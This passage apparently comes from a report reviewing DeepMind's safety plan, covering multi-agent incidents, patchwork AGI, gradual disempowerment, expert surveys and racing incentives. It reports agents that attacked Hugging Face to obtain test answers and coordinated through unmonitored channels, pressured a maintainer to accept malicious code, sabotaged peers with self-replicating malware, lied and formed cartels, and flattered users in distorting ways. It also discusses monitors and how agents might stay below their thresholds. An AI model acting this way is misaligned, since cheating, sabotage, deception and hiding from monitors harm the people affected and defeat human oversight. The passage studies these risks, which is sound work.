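Most of these programs did what their owners wanted, so the crash was not misalignment. A trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market that day, but his share of the blame is disputed, and such a fragile market might well have collapsed after some other large order. "Mistake" doesn't fit well either, because the harm came from thousands of individually unremarkable trades rather than one system's short sequence of outputs. Structural risk fits better, although the crash was unusually fast for that category.

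This gap in the definitions matters because DeepMind's reasons for setting the two areas aside do not apply to a fast cascade. DeepMind expects ordinary testing to catch mistakes, but that testing mostly examines systems one at a time. It also expects society to have time to respond to structural risks, but only an automatic safeguard built beforehand can respond within five minutes.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

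Several AI incidents of the past year involved groups of agents. Anderson reviewed three of them for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026). In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get answers to a cybersecurity test. They coordinated through channels not intended for that purpose, and at least one reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same. In another, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and also coordinated with agents from other test runs. In the third, a hacking group used a team of Claude agents to carry out an espionage campaign. Clark reports a further case from June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German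 wiki, where they shared answers to a task.

Under DeepMind's scheme, the espionage would count as misuse and the other cases as misalignment, so its plan covers all of them in principle. Anderson worries that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups. As far as he knows, all current monitoring follows each agent separately, which can miss a harmful task that several agents share. Because copies of one model tend to go wrong in the same circumstances, he recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family.

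The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence about ordinary use because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for those tests and used models that refused less often. Agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it caused it. Anderson found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack, whereas about a quarter of the agents in DeepMind's swarm objected.

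He expects the trade-offs to get harder as companies train agents to work in groups. Agents that defer readily to a group may join in its misconduct, while agents that resist outside influence may fight. Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use in a shared project, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. In a simulated contest between vending businesses, Claude lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.8, when the company left out the relevant training. This suggests that a single developer can reduce at least some group failures.

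### Patchwork AGI

DeepMind's 2025 plan mostly treats AGI as a single system that a developer can test before release. Eight months later, a different group at the company questioned this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), arguing that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to one another. For example, four agents that couldn't write a financial report alone might write one together: one finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary.

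Their argument is mainly economic. A top model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialised models and software that directs each job to the right one. Common standards for communication between agents make this easier. Nobody would need to decide to build a patchwork AGI, and it might not be clear when it had arrived. It could develop gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way to distribute tasks. Elsewhere at Google, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also expect, in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, that AGI may come from societies of agents. However, today's strongest single models are much more capable than those of 2025, so it is less obvious that a patchwork would reach AGI first.

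Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- **Market design** sets the rules under which agents trade. Every agent would have a verified owner and a reputation, and might have to put down a deposit that it loses if it causes harm. Fees would discourage agents from flooding shared databases with useless material, and circuit breakers would slow or halt activity during a cascade.
- **Safety of each agent** covers the usual requirements for a single system, such as alignment, resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to shut it down.
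- **Monitoring** looks for dangerous patterns in the whole network, including tightly connected clusters of agents whose joint abilities suddenly grow. Some of the warning thresholds would be secret, so that agents could not learn to stay just below them.
- **Regulation** adds legal liability, insurance, common standards, limits on concentrated power and international coordination.

Tomašev and colleagues hope that a network will be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because overseers can watch the messages and payments between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. The Hugging Face and wiki incidents count against this hope, because the agents communicated where nobody was looking. The layers also protect best if they fail largely independently, which is doubtful when the agents, judges and monitors all run on similar models.

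Tomašev and colleagues propose a design without test results, and they acknowledge that many of its measures still need development. The hardest part may be keeping the agents' market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Complete isolation would be safest, but agents are valuable because they affect the real world. They call this the "leakage problem". They prefer a market with a limited number of monitored openings, where people check important actions before they take effect.

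Those checks would be expensive. If a company's agents took 10 million consequential actions a year and a person spent two minutes on each, the company would need about 185 full-time reviewers and would lose much of the speed it bought the agents for. Tomašev and colleagues add that a capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Safer agents would also cost more to run, so less careful competitors could charge less. The proposal tries to offset this with safety certificates that would let companies charge more for certified agents' services, but buyers would have to value the certificates, and somebody would have to keep uncertified agents from doing the same business outside the protected market.

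### The 2026 funding call

On 11 June 2026, DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for outside research on these problems. The partners are the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), names four priority areas: realistic test environments for groups of agents, studies of how networks of agents gain abilities and become unstable, stress tests of the systems that establish agents' identities and reputations, and ways to monitor and control agents already in use.

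The full call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers grants of up to $1 million for one- or two-year projects. Only non-profit institutions can lead them. The call says a focus on the safety of individual models is "insufficient" and aims to fund work that commercial interests are unlikely to support. Applications closed on 8 August. The funders planned to notify applicants in the autumn but do not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

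Rohin Shah, the lead author of the 2025 plan, gave his reasons to Heaven (2026), in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start*. He said the main problem was that multi-agent safety was barely a research field yet. He thought academics were better able to look far ahead than company laboratories, which have more immediate concerns. But he also expected only "a few more months" before agents were so numerous across the economy that the risks became a real concern, and he wanted to act before then. Projects that start after an autumn decision and run for a year or two will mostly produce their results after that point.

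DeepMind's 2025 plan left most harms from interaction to future work, but the company now treats them as urgent. Its own researchers have produced a proposed defence and one of the clearest experiments. Through the call, though, DeepMind still leaves outsiders much of the work of building a field, with funding that Heaven describes as dwarfed by the budgets of its own research teams. Outsiders can build simulations and test protocols, but to find out how agents behave in actual use they would need records that the developers hold. The published terms of the call do not promise access to those records.

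## Could AI harm society without anyone intending it?

The failures among AI agents took minutes or days, and somebody could usually find the event that set them off. Most of what DeepMind's plan calls structural risk is slower and has no such event. The idea goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay that Remco Zwetsloot wrote with Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the plan, when both worked at universities. They objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a malicious user or a faulty system, and so to remedies that act on that step.

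Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the First World War. On one well-known reading, Europe's railways helped to cause it, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about this, but if the reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Changing one person's behaviour would have left the risk about the same, which is essentially the counterfactual test in DeepMind's plan.

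They think AI can change the situation people are in. For example, a government that feared AI would help a rival find its missiles and submarines might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting. They also think existing pressures shape AI. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash itself would not count as a structural risk under DeepMind's test, since one company could have left the brake on, but the pressure that led to it was common to the whole industry.

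### DeepMind's list

Shah and colleagues sort their examples of structural risk by scale. For individuals, they worry about AI companions, about people losing a sense of achievement as AI does more of their work, and about people not knowing what to trust once AI produces most information. For societies, they list misinformation and inequality that make democracies harder to run, surveillance that helps dictatorships last, and values that stop developing because everyone consults the same assistant on moral questions. They also mention that AI systems might be conscious, which would raise the question of how to treat them. Globally, they worry that AI might make deniable attacks easier and upset the balance between attack and defence.

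Some of these harms are intentional, such as a dictator using AI to watch his citizens or a government launching a deniable attack. At most, the structural part is that AI changes what such people can get away with.

The largest example, and the one that fits best, is that AI systems might take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity has gradually lost control. The plan leaves out this form of lost control, which the first International AI Safety Report called "passive" and Shah and colleagues equate with gradual disempowerment.

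### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors gave the standard account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The paper starts by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep these institutions serving them partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the institutions need their labour and thinking. A dockers' strike works because the port cannot run without them, and a government that treats its people badly enough may run short of taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

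AI could remove the need for people one job at a time. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to competitors that replace theirs. Workers then lose their wages and their power to strike. Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to the state in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of their paper for a machine-learning conference. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. Culture could drift too. Until now, an ideology that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them, but that limit weakens once machines can do the work and spread the ideas.

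These losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI would lobby for laws that suit them. The state would gain new power over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against the state or the companies. By the time most people wanted to undo these changes, they would have fewer ways to make governments or companies respond. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be global and permanent, and that people could lose the resources they need to live well. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

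Oil states are a partial precedent, because governments that rely on oil revenue often give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that this would leave all of them powerless, because somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they earn wages, competition from cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the copies, and governments can tax whatever is left. Human owners would then also account for most of the demand for culture, whoever produced it.

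The critic concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much capital, so the argument leads to an extreme concentration of power among humans. That is really different from humans losing power altogether if the question is whether humanity survives with somebody in charge, but the difference is much smaller for a person who owns nothing and whose vote no longer matters.

The critic also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could drift into losing power if their AI systems were aligned. They could ask a truthful and extremely capable adviser where events were heading. These leaders would be few, would deal with one another repeatedly, and could use AI to help them reach agreements. The critic guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration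 of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Good advice does not always lead to action, though. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done less than those warnings call for. People may also not want the truth. The critic tried to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who prefer flattering assistants. People who object to the trend use AI less, so they control a shrinking share of the economy, while those who profit from it adopt beliefs that justify it. The critic found this version more convincing than expected.

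The critic also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might govern better. It might govern better for a while, but people who no longer had any leverage could not take the decisions back if the system turned out to be less well aligned than they thought.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two such scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include feedback that makes the trouble worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. In both, people slide towards catastrophe without organising any serious opposition, which he finds historically implausible. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries, so they may not all follow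 the same path.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power steadily, but it is only partly reassuring. Jedlička expects conflict, and thinks the worst disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of very powerful AI, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Resistance also works best while people still have something to withhold. A general strike in a half-automated economy might win concessions that one held ten years later, after more automation, could not. If AI spreads slowly through important work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would keep that leverage for longer.

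### Alignment and time

DeepMind's point that better alignment would help society carry out solutions to structural problems is correct but limited. For example, a law requiring AI systems to give voters honest advice would not work if nobody knew how to build an honest system.

Alignment does not solve this problem, however, and may speed it up. Suppose every company's AI does exactly what its owner asks. The owners ask for lower costs, and the systems cut costs by replacing staff. The more reliably a system follows instructions, the safer it is to give it a job that a person used to do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Their critic replies that aligned systems would also warn people and help them coordinate, but that depends on whether companies sell such systems and whether customers want them. The critic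 acknowledges that society might learn how to make AI truthful and then choose not to.

The plan also assumes there will be time to respond to structural harms. The critic suggests leaving much of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. But in their section on accelerating progress, Shah and colleagues warn that once AI automates research, there may be "very little calendar time" to react to new developments. They cite one model in which AI goes from doing a fifth of human cognitive work to nearly all of it in about three years, and another estimate that puts the chance of a century's technological progress within a decade above 50%. They also cite much lower forecasts from economists, including one that AI will add no more than 0.9% to American output over ten years.

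If the faster estimate is right, a four-year parliamentary term would bring as much technological change as 40 years do at the usual pace. AI could speed up technical safety research to match, but it is much less clear how to speed up an election, a court case or a treaty without taking people out of it. Taking them out would be a form of the problem to be solved. So the claim about time is safe only if progress is slow, an assumption deliberately left out of the rest of the plan.

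### What surveys and conversations can show

Nobody can yet measure a loss of influence that might take decades, but two recent studies measure things close to it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in which they had expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

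| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts therefore rated two structural risks almost as highly as the dangers that dominate most safety plans. With safeguards in place, their estimates also stayed above 10% for inequality and unemployment, but fell by more than half for competition. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher starting estimates had more room to fall, so the drop for competition may not mean that the experts consider it unusually easy to reduce.

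The percentages themselves deserve little trust. The survey's catastrophic category included more than a million deaths and a global collapse of democracy, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The participants specialized in AI risk but had no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues. Only 68 claimed expertise in competition and 80 in concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues add that sudden security disasters may be easier to imagine on a catastrophic scale than gradual social change, so the survey could understate the slow risks relative to the others. The survey also looked only five years ahead, which leaves out most of the period that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

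The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looked at behaviour. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used automated, privacy-preserving analysis to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's values with the assistant's judgement, or lead the user to act against those values. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some of these cases, Claude agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

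That rate is low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases among them. Two other findings matter more in the long run. The share of such conversations rose over time, and users rated them higher than other conversations. If companies train their assistants on user approval, or use it to sell them, they may be rewarding the loss of judgement that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who wrote that paper with Kulveit, also worked on the Claude study.

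Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm in single conversations and did not follow people over time to see whether they became less independent. The rise they found might partly reflect changes in who uses Claude and for what. Even a clear decline in individual judgement would not show that companies or governments had stopped needing people. Some of what they found is flattery, which DeepMind's plan already counts as misalignment. A developer can reduce flattery on its own, though it risks losing customers to a more agreeable rival.

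### A race that no company can leave

That risk is a small case of the structural problem closest to DeepMind's own business. In an invented example, five companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each has a 20% chance of winning. If all are careful, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, so each company's expected winnings are 19.6. A company that cuts its safety testing doubles its own chance of winning to 40% and adds two percentage points to the risk of disaster. Its expected winnings rise to 38.4, so it has a strong reason to cut testing.

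The other four companies have the same reason to cut testing. Once all five have done so, each again has a 20% chance of winning, but the risk of disaster is 12% and each company's prospects have fallen to 17.6. Everybody is worse off, including the public, which had no chance of winning the prize. If only one company returned to full testing, it would reduce the risk only to 10% and cut its own chance of winning to about 9%. Only a rule that binds all five would return them to where they started.

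People inside the industry have begun asking for such a rule. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out what a law might contain. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

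Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit. His suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork that might put a small one out of business, and a waiting period that applies to everyone also preserves the leader's lead. Public support from several rivals doesn't show whether he is right, because companies would ask for a common rule whether they were trapped in a dangerous race or wanted to keep newcomers out.

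It would be easier to tell the two apart by a law's details than by its supporters' motives. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would not affect most small companies, and the waiting period would apply first to whichever company was ahead. A law that required costly licences for ordinary models would fit Sacks's description much better. His objection also doesn't address the race itself, and if the companies' proposal is self-serving, that is a reason to have somebody else write the rule.

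An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the employees asked for an international effort. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that this is harder than domestic regulation because no body has authority over the countries involved. They took some hope from the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, and from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences during the Cold War and lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. A pause of 60 to 90 days would do little directly about gradual disempowerment, but it would give governments slightly more time to notice it.

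### Who is responsible for the slow harms?

The experts in the Delphi study only partly agreed with DeepMind that a developer is badly placed to deal with structural risks. For nearly all 24 risks, they considered developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they considered users and the public the most exposed. But Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards on a model cannot fix problems caused by the structure of markets and the distribution of wealth. They assign those problems to competition policy, labour protection and other public institutions.

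Governments have spent modestly on the subject. In October 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, opened a grant programme for "systemic" safety, which focuses more on AI's effects on society and infrastructure than on how a single model behaves. The first round offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects. The programme's planned total was £8.5 million, roughly the size of DeepMind's later funding call on interacting agents. The government's examples of risks were deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks and unexpected failures in sectors such as finance. These harms mostly have visible victims and happen at a specific time, so they are easier to study than a slow loss of influence.
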